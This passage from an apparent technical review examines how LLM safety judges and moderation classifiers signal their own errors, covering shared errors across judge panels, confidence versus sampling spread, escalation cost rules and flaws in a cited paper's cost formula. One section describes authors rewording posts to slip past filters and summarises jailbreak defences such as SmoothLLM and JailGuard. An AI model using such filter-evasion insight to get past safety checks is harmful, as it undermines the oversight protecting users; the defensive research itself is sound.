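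Hossain and colleagues compared five small open-weight judges with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges had to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. The last two columns below are estimates from the formulas above, assuming that judges in the same group are equally accurate.

| Judges | Data | Accuracy | Error correlation | Two judges both wrong | One judge's errors exposed by another |
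|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | RewardBench | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 53% |
| GPT, Claude, Grok | RewardBench | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 40% |
| Open-weight | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65% | 0.29 | 19% | 46% |
| GPT, Claude, Grok | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 0.60 | 21% | 28% |

On RewardBench, the stronger judges made far fewer shared errors in total than the weaker ones, although a larger fraction of their errors was shared. On the safety pairs, they made at least as many shared errors as the weaker judges. Majority voting among the three strong judges was 68.0% accurate on these pairs, slightly below their average individual accuracy.

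Wrong labels could explain part of this. A judge that is 92% accurate disagrees with the labels on 8% of pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong, half of those disagreements could be correct verdicts, which other good judges would share. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open-weight judges, for which wrong labels account for a small share of the errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct check on a different task, rough numerical estimation. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

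### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the questions Kim and colleagues had used, with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

But the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers, so a blind spot all the models shared would count as a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 classifiers of one type, which seemed uncorrelated until the researchers added other types to the analysis. They also proved that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

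Independent measures of difficulty explain less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* grouped items by how much the human annotators had disagreed, and the grouping explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. A finer grouping explained 13.5%.

Shared ignorance can make forecasting errors highly correlated, because every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. This may explain part of the result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but on different questions.

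Disagreement misses shared errors whatever their cause, but human reviewers are more likely to correct a blind spot that only machines share.

### What other models can recover

Some errors that one model always repeats are easy for another model to avoid. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This test of overlap is strict, because a single different answer among Llama's samples excluded a question from the 9.6%.

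Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a detector. They trained probes on the internal activations of both the answering model and an outside verifier that read the answer, then combined the two scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the AUROC was 0.825 with Qwen's activations alone, 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier added, and 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier instead. This method requires access to both models' activations. When only judges' token probabilities are available, SCUR can still rank some of the errors on which most judges agree.

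Combining strong and weak judges also makes a panel more diverse. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges on RewardBench. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok did better on their own, at 93.3%.

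The weak judges' disagreements also include many false alarms. With the figures above, disagreement with an open-weight judge would expose about 55% of a 92%-accurate judge's errors, compared with 40% for another frontier judge. But the open-weight judge would disagree with the 92%-accurate judge on about 35% of pairs, compared with 6% for the frontier judge. The 92%-accurate judge would be wrong in only one in eight of its disagreements with the open-weight judge, compared with one in two for the frontier judge.

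A more selective approach is to replace redundant members of a panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each of four datasets and replaced at most two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that was more accurate by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and had more varied errors. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. They searched for panels and measured accuracy on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck.

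*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members. Diversity can therefore help even when the effective number of votes is low, but adding another model can't supply a missing conversation or correct an error in the policy that every judge received.

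### Authors who choose their wording to pass a filter

An error rate measured on ordinary posts can be far too low for posts worded to get past the filter. Suppose the filter passes a group of ordinary posts with a confidence of 0.97, and 3% of them are harmful. An author who tries several wordings of a threat and posts the one that passes has selected for the filter's mistakes. Among posts chosen this way, the harmful share could be close to 100% at the same confidence.

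Selected wordings can also be fragile, because they exploit a narrow weakness. A small change to the wording may restore the right verdict, so unusual spread can be a sign of attack. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on chatbots, using jailbreaks and prompt injections.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, make several copies of a prompt and randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each. The chatbot answers every copy, and the defence takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful, then returns one that matches the vote. If each altered copy independently defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that a majority of *N* copies does so, for odd *N*, is

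Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from (N + 1)/2 to N.

When α is 0.8, five copies succeed 94% of the time and nine copies 98%. When α is 0.4, five copies succeed 32% of the time and nine copies 27%, so adding copies makes the defence worse.

The defence worked best against machine-generated strings of nonsense appended to a harmful request. Without it, these attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. With more than six copies and enough altered characters, success fell below 1% on both. Even two copies reduced it to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. Against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, the defence only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, perhaps because such prompts still make sense after a few characters are changed.

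This protection makes the chatbot slower and its answers worse for ordinary users. The chatbot has to answer every copy of the prompt, and with 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on everyday reasoning questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by answering the original prompt whenever the vote found no attack. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character edits with changes that keep the meaning.

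*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses spread to detect attacks on chatbots. It makes eight variants of each input, collects the chatbot's response to each, and flags the input if the responses differ by more than a set threshold. In a test on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 successful attacks of 12 types and 6,000 harmless prompts, it caught 86.1% of the attacks, and 80.6% of the inputs it flagged were attacks.

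By these figures, it also flagged about 830 of the harmless prompts, or 14%. Attacks made up 40% of the test set, far more than in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were attacks, the same rates would give 86 correct alarms and about 1,370 false ones, so only 6% of alarms would be genuine. Performance on new data could be worse, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold using 70% of the data they then reported results on. They also warn that the system may fail on types of attack it hasn't seen.

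Rewording was among the less accurate ways to make the variants. Accuracy was 75.2% with synonym replacement, 80.9% with translation, and 84.7% with marker text inserted mainly into important sentences. Zhang and colleagues found that synonym replacement and translation subtly changed the meaning of harmless prompts, which caused more false alarms.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, generally make such methods less effective, although the one that Robey and colleagues tried against SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary attack.

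## Spread compared with token confidence on moderation data

Spread is worth measuring only if it ranks errors better than token confidence does, or if combining the two improves the ranking. The earliest comparisons on moderation data used classifiers much smaller than today's judges.

### Dropout and ensembles on toxic comments

Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to spot toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then ran it on comments from about 50 English-language news sites, which covered other topics and contained more new words and disguised spellings. They compared a single BERT, a BERT with its predictions averaged over ten dropout passes, and an ensemble of ten BERTs.

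The uncertainty score was always p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of "toxic", averaged when there were several passes or models. For a single model, this ranks comments exactly as token confidence does. For dropout and ensembles, it depends only on how close the average probability is to 0.5. The comparison therefore measures how much averaging helps, but doesn't test disagreement between passes or models as a separate uncertainty score.

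| Method | Error-ranking AUROC, Wikipedia | Error-ranking AUROC, news sites | Accuracy, news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.923 | 0.941 | 96.3% |
| Dropout | 0.928 | 0.950 | 96.7% |
| Ensemble | 0.925 | 0.942 | 96.3% |

Using ten dropout passes or ten models improved the ranking by at most 0.009. Dropout's verdicts differed slightly from the single model's, so part of its small gain may come from having a different set of errors to rank.

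The order of the review queue mattered more. When moderators saw the most uncertain comments first instead of the most toxic, the share of reviewed comments that the classifier had misclassified rose by more than 30 percentage points. With enough reviewers, ordering by toxicity became more efficient, probably because false alarms were more common than misses.

### Adding distance from the training data

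Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, trained BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, on five toxicity datasets. They combined token confidence with a second signal, the distance between a new text's internal representation and those of the training examples. Their hybrid score relies on token confidence for familiar texts. For unfamiliar texts, they ranked the texts by each signal and took a weighted average of the two ranks, with the weight tuned on held-out examples.

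These are ELECTRA's results with one of the three distance measures. Each figure is the sum of the losses over all levels of coverage, so only comparisons within a row make sense. Lower is better.

| Dataset | Token confidence | Distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Twitter | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate | 380 | 386 | 386 |

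Only the improvement on ParaDetox is large compared with the variation between training runs. All three distance measures did worse than token confidence on the Twitter test set, which consists of tweets on which annotators disagreed. Distance can help detect unfamiliar text, but an ambiguous tweet may be similar to thousands of others.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried ensembles, which increased computing time by 400%, compared with less than 5% for the hybrid. On ImplicitHate, a collection of mostly veiled hate speech, only the ensembles clearly beat token confidence.

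### From trained classifiers to judges

Both teams trained their classifiers on moderation labels, so they could measure distance from the training data or train several copies. A judge instead reads the policy in its prompt. An operator seldom has the judge's training data and can't afford to train the judge ten times, but can easily reword its instructions or sample its reasoning repeatedly.

Token probability also means something different in a judge than in BERT, because BERT was trained on toxicity labels and a judge is trained to write text and follow instructions. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) compared GPT-4 with RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on hate speech labels. RoBERTa's confidence was a much better guide to which verdicts to keep than either GPT-4's token probability or its stated confidence. Good results for token confidence in small trained classifiers therefore don't guarantee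 good results in judges.

### Seven benchmarks and six judges

Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark offers the most direct comparison for judges. It takes 198 to 200 items, about half of them harmful, from each of seven public datasets. These are BeaverTails, XSTest, ToxiGen, Aegis (many kinds of harm in exchanges with chatbots), Ethics (everyday moral judgments), WildGuard (which includes jailbreaks) and ToxiChat (offensive dialogue).

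Six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters judged every item. Each chose between two lettered options and stated a confidence from 1 to 10, without reasoning first.

To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items. Their Cohen's kappa with the benchmark's labels was 0.89 and 0.87, respectively. On the 25 Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the two models agreed with each other at 0.91. Some predictions counted as errors on Aegis may therefore be correct, with the label wrong instead.

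All six judges were overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced Llama's ECE from 0.368 to 0.118 and Mistral's from 0.198 to 0.035, but it doesn't affect any of the figures below.

| Judge | Error rate, all verdicts | Error rate, most confident half | AURC, token confidence | AURC, stated confidence | AURC, agreement of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
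| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

At 50% coverage, keeping the answers with the highest token confidence cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two-thirds and OLMo's by less than a quarter. OLMo's confidence wasn't comparable between kinds of content. Keeping the most confident half of each dataset, instead of the most confident half overall, lowered OLMo's error rate from 24.7% to 19.3%.

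Token confidence had the lowest AURC for all six judges. Agreement among five samples had the highest for every judge except OLMo, where it practically tied with stated confidence. Agreement's AURC was above the 95% confidence interval for token confidence for all six. The AURC of stated confidence was within that interval for Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral and Llama, so its disadvantage is less certain.

### Why agreement did so badly

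Agreement ranked errors barely better than chance. Its AURC was 85% to 94% of the error rate, compared with 35% to 76% for token confidence.

Overconfidence probably explains most of this. The best scaling temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.1. About a quarter of its verdicts with a scaled confidence of 0.75 should be wrong. Their scaled logit gap is ln 3, or 1.1, so the raw gap is 1.1 × 8.1 = 8.9 and the raw probability is 0.9999. Five samples at temperature 1 would all match 99.9% of the time. They would also match for verdicts with a raw gap of 20, which have a scaled confidence of 0.92. Five samples would therefore almost never distinguish the two groups, even though their logit gaps differ.

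Safety-Flag's judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, so repeated sampling could only give a noisy estimate of the token probability. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the expected squared error of such an estimate into sampling noise and the model's own error. Reading the logits removes only the sampling noise.

Five answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen take about as much computation as one from the 32-billion-parameter version, so the table also allows a rough comparison at equal compute. Agreement among the small model's five answers had an AURC of 0.190, compared with 0.048 for the large model's token confidence. Much of that gap comes from the large model making fewer errors, but an operator with a fixed compute budget would benefit from that too.

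### Guards, reasoning and altered prompts

Hu also ran four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out Ethics. Their false-alarm rates were 4% to 19%, compared with an average of 33% for the general models. Their miss rates ranged from 11% for WildGuard to 50% for ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm. (WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage, because their training data overlapped with the datasets of the same names.)

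The guards' AURCs ranged from 0.069 to 0.174. With balanced items, the error rate is roughly the average of the false-alarm and miss rates, so these AURCs were about 47% to 64% of the error rate. The general models averaged 55%, so the guards' confidence ranked errors about as well as the general models' did. Hu didn't measure agreement between repeated answers for the guards.

The comparison of signals leaves out R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained to reason. Spread across repeated samples might have worked best on this model, because different chains of reasoning could have led to different verdicts. Using token confidence after a single chain, the model had an error rate of 18.5% and an AURC of 0.121. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4-mini, whose interface hides the token probabilities, so an operator would need some other signal.

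Safety-Flag has no ranking by spread across rewordings, but Hu changed the prompt for four judges on three datasets and reports the resulting error rates. Rewording the instructions changed whether a judge leaned toward over-flagging or under-flagging in one of 12 cases, while swapping the option letters changed it in four. In two of the cases, the published rates show how many of the changed verdicts had been wrong.

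On XSTest, a rewording cut Llama's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49% and raised its miss rate only from 0% to 1%. At least 93% of the verdicts that changed must have been wrong originally, compared with 48.5% of all its original verdicts. A changed verdict was therefore an excellent sign of an error here, though about half of the wrong verdicts didn't change.

On Ethics, swapping the letters raised OLMo's false-alarm rate from 3% to 73% and lowered its miss rate from 80% to 2%. After the swap, OLMo flagged most items, and about three-quarters of its verdicts changed. Only about half of the changed verdicts had been wrong before the swap, compared with roughly 40% of all its verdicts. A review queue of the changed verdicts would have been long, and reviewers would have found errors in it only slightly more often than in a random sample.

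### What spread adds once confidence is known

A signal that ranks errors poorly by itself can still be useful if it catches errors that token confidence misses. No moderation study appears to have measured whether rewording or repeated sampling does this, so the best evidence comes from other tasks.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied this question in image classifiers, using six mild changes to the images, such as a two-degree rotation and a slight blur. They start from the fact that a label can flip only if the change moves the logits enough to close the gap between the top two classes, and the original output already contains that gap. Flips can therefore add information only if, among images with the same original logits, the logits tend to move differently when the prediction is wrong than when it is right.

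The same reasoning applies to a safety verdict. Suppose some posts all have a logit gap of 3, and rewording shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount centred on 0. If the standard deviation is 3 for wrong verdicts and 1 for right ones, a rewording flips 16% of the wrong verdicts and 0.1% of the right ones, so a flip is strong evidence of error. If the standard deviation is 2 for both, a rewording flips 7% of each, and a flip gives no evidence of error beyond what the gap already gives.

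The image classifiers were close to the second case. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, a score based on stability under the six changes had an average AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for ordinary confidence. The stability score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Adding label stability to a logistic model that already used confidence and the logit gap improved it by 0.001.

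Kalita and Singh found two exceptions. Stability ranked errors better than the logit gap on images with added noise. It also distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, which did worse than chance because the attacks tended to raise it. If text behaves similarly, spread is most likely to add useful information on posts worded to get past the filter. But rewording changes a text more than a slight blur changes a photograph, so the small gain on ordinary images may not carry over to text.

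*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers with a token probability of at least 0.95, which holds confidence nearly constant. Agreement between sampled answers detected errors with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's full token distribution did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. This suggests testing whether the probability a judge puts on words other than the two verdicts, which renormalizing discards, also helps detect errors.

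*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a different second signal on moderation data. A commercial model answered yes-or-no questions about 142,658 news-site comments: whether each was toxic, and whether it was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on. The second signal was the average entropy of the model's answers to six of these narrower questions. It had an AUROC of 0.750 for identifying the quarter of comments on which people disagreed most, compared with 0.457 for the model's confidence in its toxicity answer.

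Confidence, however, was better at limiting the penalty for mistakes when a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm. Choosing comments for review by confidence gave an average penalty of 0.504 over all levels of coverage, compared with 0.542 for the narrower questions and 0.546 for random choice. When a miss counted only twice as much, the narrower questions did better. The two signals clearly contained different information, but Yadav didn't test them together. On hate speech from another platform, the narrower questions detected human disagreement little better than chance, at 0.52.

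One earlier result suggests that rewording may still be useful. In Shroff's sentiment test, a single rewording exposed at least as many errors as low confidence did. If the two signals caught mostly different errors, using both would be much better than using either alone, but the published counts don't show how many errors both caught.

Extra passes have helped more often when their outputs were averaged than when their spread was measured. For networks trained on small images, Kalita and Singh raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 by averaging confidence over flipped and shifted copies, though the same method brought no gain on another set of models. For Weng and colleagues' image-safety judges, the entropy of the average probability also ranked errors better than the spread around it, and predictive entropy did better than vote entropy in the SCUR tests. An operator who runs a judge on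 five wordings and can read the logits should probably average the probabilities before counting how often the verdict flips.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would use one model, one set of posts and one verdict per post, normally the verdict on the original wording, so that every uncertainty signal has the same errors to rank. A majority vote would change some verdicts, and therefore the errors, so its accuracy should be reported in a separate column.

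*Mind the Generation Process* (2025) left agreement between samples out of its comparison, partly because the extra passes would have made the comparison unfair. It would be better to give every method the same compute budget. With six passes, a researcher could compare six samples, six wordings and the average probability over those six wordings. The comparison should also include one pass of a larger model, with its lower error rate reported separately. The budget should include tokens used for reasoning and for writing paraphrases.

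The area under a curve also depends on how one treats tied scores. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that agreement between samples fell from first place to fourth when steps replaced straight lines between the measured points on the curve. Agreement is sensitive to this change because its scores often tie. *ShiftGuard*'s rule for ties avoids the choice between steps and lines.

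To measure the added value, a researcher can fit two models of whether a verdict is wrong on half of the posts and compare them on the other half. One uses only the size of the logit gap, |z|, and the other adds the spread *s*:

log odds of error = b₀ + b₁|z| + b₂s.

The improvement in AUROC or AURC on the second half measures what spread adds. A further model should replace *s* with the average probability over the same wordings. If it does equally well, the benefit comes from averaging rather than from the disagreement between wordings. Running the original prompt as many times as there are rewordings would show how much of the spread is noise.

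The posts should resemble real traffic, or at least be weighted to match it. On Safety-Flag's balanced items, false alarms account for about 15% of OLMo's errors. If only 2.5% of posts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, false alarms would account for about 88%. A signal that finds misses well could therefore look strong on the balanced items and weak when harmful posts are rare. Posts with a token confidence above 0.9 and posts written to evade the filter need separate results, because spread has the most to add there.

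Such a test needs many errors. Gemma made about 240 on Safety-Flag's roughly 1,400 items. With that many errors, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.04, by a standard approximation. Comparing two signals on the same posts narrows the interval, but a gain of 0.01 could still be luck. A judge that errs on 5% of ordinary posts would need about 4,800 labelled posts to make as many errors.

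## Deciding which cases go to a human

An escalation rule balances the chance and severity of a wrong verdict against the resources a review takes and the chance that the reviewer is wrong too.

### The cost of acting and the cost of asking

Let *e* be the chance that the machine's verdict on a post is wrong, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong verdict, *R* the cost of a review, and *h* the chance that the reviewer gets this post wrong. Acting on the verdict costs e × C on average, and escalating it costs R + h × C. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

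e > R/C + h.

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and a wrong verdict costs $10, so R/C is 0.05. With a perfect reviewer, the operator should escalate every verdict with more than a 5% chance of error. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold doubles to 10%. If the post is so ambiguous that reviewers get it wrong 30% of the time, the threshold is 35%. The operator should estimate the reviewer's error rate, *h*, from posts like those being escalated, because reviewers probably make more mistakes on them than on a random sample.

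Misses and false alarms usually have different costs. Suppose leaving up a harmful post costs $10, removing a harmless one costs $2, and a human review costs $0.50 and is always correct. If *p* is the chance that the post is harmful, leaving it up costs 10p dollars on average and removing it costs 2(1 − p). Leaving it up is cheapest when *p* is below 0.05, removing it is cheapest when *p* is above 0.75, and review is cheapest in between. Token confidence is the same when *p* is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, but review is cheapest in the first case and removal in the second.

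These thresholds work only with calibrated probabilities, so raw token confidence, which usually runs too high, would escalate too few verdicts.

### A fixed number of reviewers

Most operators have a fixed number of reviewers and pay them whether or not the queue is full. One more review therefore adds no cost, and the benefit of reviewing a post is (*e* − *h*) × *C*. The best queue contains the posts with the largest positive benefit, up to the number that reviewers can handle. If *h* and *C* are the same for every post, only the order of *e* matters, so any score that ranks errors well is sufficient.

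If reviewers can check only 500 posts a day, the threshold for review varies with traffic. The last post to fit in the queue might have an 8% chance of error on a quiet day and a 15% chance on a busy one.

When errors cost more on some posts than on others, ranking posts by uncertainty alone isn't enough. Suppose missing a credible threat costs $200 and wrongly removing a mild insult costs $2. With a perfect reviewer, checking a post that was left up but has a 2% chance of being a credible threat saves $4 on average. Checking a removed insult with a 30% chance that the removal was wrong saves $0.60. The possible threat should be reviewed first, but a queue ordered by uncertainty would put the insult first.

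### Training a model to predict the judge's errors

An operator with labelled examples can combine several signals into one estimate of *e*. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Most of them work at Zefr, which checks whether online content is suitable for advertisers.

Each judge in the study answered with a single digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence was inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition was inconclusive. It also rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". From the token probabilities, Bachar and colleagues computed the highest probability, the gap between the top two, the entropy and several variants of these, both for the five most likely tokens and for the four valid digits alone. When a judge answered 2 or 3, they kept that answer as a feature and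 ran the prompt again with only "yes" and "no" allowed. The features include no measure of spread across samples, rewordings or models.

The error predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It chooses weights *w* and a constant *b* to minimize

(1/N) Σ (z_i − w·f_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²,

where f_i holds the features of verdict *i*, and z_i is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty λ‖w‖² keeps the weights stable when features overlap heavily, as entropy and the highest probability do. A further step converts the output to a probability that the verdict is right.

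Bachar and colleagues used two datasets. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 English texts, and each pairing of a text with a category, such as hate or self-harm, counted as a separate case. The other dataset has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and injury, drugs, and children's content. The test sets had about 900 text cases with 135 errors and about 300 videos with 45 errors.

On the text cases, the trained predictor ranked errors better than the best single signal for all seven judges, by an average of 0.037 in AUROC. The gain was 0.099 for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.002 for GPT-4o. On the videos, the predictor improved the ranking for three of nine judges. It was worse by less than 0.01 for five, and clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where AUROC fell from 0.752 to 0.683. Many of these video differences could be due to chance, since there were only 45 errors per judge,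 but the predictor also had only about 800 videos to learn from, compared with about 3,500 texts.

Bachar and colleagues also had the judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. They report that this inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so they excluded those runs from their results and advise against written reasoning in this setting. They give no figures, but the finding agrees with the more detailed measurements by Chegini and colleagues.

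### An error counted twice

The study's largest claim is that, for GPT-4o-mini on the text cases, the trained predictor cut costs by 71%, from $132 with the best single signal to $38. Trusting every verdict cost $127. These figures depend on a cost formula that contains a mistake.

Let *M* be the number of wrong verdicts that the system trusts, *K* the number of wrong verdicts that it escalates, and *U* the number of right verdicts that it escalates. With perfect reviewers, the total cost is

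C × M + R × (K + U).

Trusting every verdict would cost C × (M + K). Subtracting this gives the cost relative to always trusting:

(R − C) × K + R × U.

The published formula is

C × M + (R − C) × K + R × U.

The formula adds a cost for missed errors, as a total cost should, but it also subtracts *C* for every error the system catches, as a relative cost should. Each caught error is therefore counted twice, because it is left out of *M* and *C* is also subtracted for it.

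Bachar and colleagues set R/C to about 0.64, so with perfect reviewers the ordinary rule escalates a verdict when its chance of error is above 0.64. The published formula makes a caught error worth 2C, which halves the threshold to 0.32. A verdict must then be at least 68% likely to be right to skip review, up from 36%. In practice, the threshold that minimized the published cost was usually near 0.5, perhaps because the predictor's scores weren't perfectly calibrated.

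The reported costs include the double credit. If 135 errors cost $127, each error costs about $0.94 and each review about $0.60. The 148 reviews for GPT-4o-mini would then cost $89 before counting any missed errors, but the reported total is $38.

The ordinary cost can be recovered from the published figures. It is half the sum of the always-trust cost, the cost of the reviews and the reported cost. For the text cases, where trusting every verdict cost $127, this gives:

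| Judge | Reported cost, trained predictor | Ordinary cost, trained predictor | Ordinary cost, best single signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $38 | $127 | $229 |
| GPT-4o | $51 | $134 | $183 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $45 | $150 | $176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $77 | $170 | $219 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $41 | $133 | $175 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $69 | $170 | $201 |
| Qwen3-14B | $56 | $153 | $137 |

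The predictor still beat the best single signal for six of the seven judges, but it saved nothing compared with trusting every verdict. The same calculation gives no saving on the videos. For GPT-4o-mini, about 95 of the 148 escalated text verdicts were wrong. That is 64%, the share at which a review at these prices breaks even.

The predictor may still be useful. Bachar and colleagues chose its thresholds to minimize the wrong quantity, and the ordinary rule would have escalated fewer verdicts. The assumed cost of an error is also very low, because it includes only the business lost when users leave. If a wrong verdict cost $10 and a review still cost $0.60, a review would be worth paying for whenever the chance of error was above 6%.

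In an extended version of the paper, Bachar and colleagues include a table of costs at three values of the ratio R/C to show that their conclusions don't depend on the ratio. If the same cases are escalated each time, cost should rise linearly with R/C. But the costs for GPT-4o-mini are 78 at a ratio of 0.4, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9, so the table can't support the claim.

### Missing evidence and unclear policy

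The digits 2 and 3 show the operator why a case is doubtful. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases with an unclear definition to revise the policy or retrain the model. Both flags mostly mark ambiguity rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. A senior reviewer can resolve a case with missing evidence only by seeing material the judge didn't, such as the full video or the earlier conversation.

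The judges used these digits in fewer than 5% of cases, but removing the two flags from the predictor still raised the reported cost, most visibly for the two Gemini Flash-Lite models. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%, and removing the token probabilities raised it the most for most judges. All these costs include the double credit, so the order of importance is more reliable than the amounts. The study doesn't test whether the judges gave the right reason, for instance by asking reviewers if evidence was missing.

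### An outside model that checks the guard

An operator who sees only a guard's verdicts can train another model to predict which ones are wrong. In CorrectGuard, Faulkner and colleagues gave an outside model the text and the guard's verdict and asked whether the verdict was right. They designed the method for services whose privacy rules forbid people to read users' inputs, so real traffic can't be labeled. To simulate unseen traffic, they trained on 12 of their 13 datasets and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

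The strongest version used GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt. GPT-5.4's best accuracy at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones was 84% for Granite Guardian, 79% for Qwen3Guard and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Always assuming that the guard was right gave an average accuracy of 58%, 68% and 69%, respectively.

GPT-5.4 returned only a yes or no, so Faulkner and colleagues tested ranking with smaller models that gave probabilities. Some were language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. Another was a small network that took an embedding, a vector representing the text's meaning, as input. With random ranking, AURC ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, depending on the guard. The best outside model for each guard lowered it to 0.17–0.22.

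That is a large improvement in ranking, but it still leaves reviewers with a lot of work. At an error rate of 10% among accepted verdicts, the best models kept only 24% to 36% of their verdicts, and at 15% they kept 37.5% to 52%. On 10,000 posts, the 10% target would mean at least 6,400 escalations. Faulkner and colleagues propose sending these cases to a stronger automated system where privacy rules allow it. The test datasets contain many attacks, so a guard on ordinary traffic would start with fewer errors and keep more of its verdicts.

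The outside models were unreliable on unfamiliar data. Their lowest average ECE was 0.206, so a predicted chance of error can't be used directly in the cost rule. For Qwen3Guard, the three GPT-5.4 versions did better than assuming the guard was always right on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. A fine-tuned Llama model lowered accuracy for two of the three guards. The method did worst under the strictest privacy setting, where the outside model received only a scrambled binary fingerprint of each text. In that setting, at the 10% target, it kept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and under 2% of the other two guards'.

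With two possible labels, predicting whether a verdict is right is the same task as classifying the text. If the outside model predicts that an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, it is classifying the text as safe. CorrectGuard is therefore close to a jury of two models, with the advantage that the outside model has examples of the guard's past mistakes. An operator who can afford to run GPT-5.4 on every post should also test it as the classifier, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

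### Probes inside the judge

With an open-weight judge, the operator can instead predict errors from the judge's internal activations. Radharapu and colleagues train probes on the activations at the last token, preferably from a middle layer, by minimizing squared error, as in the ridge regression above.

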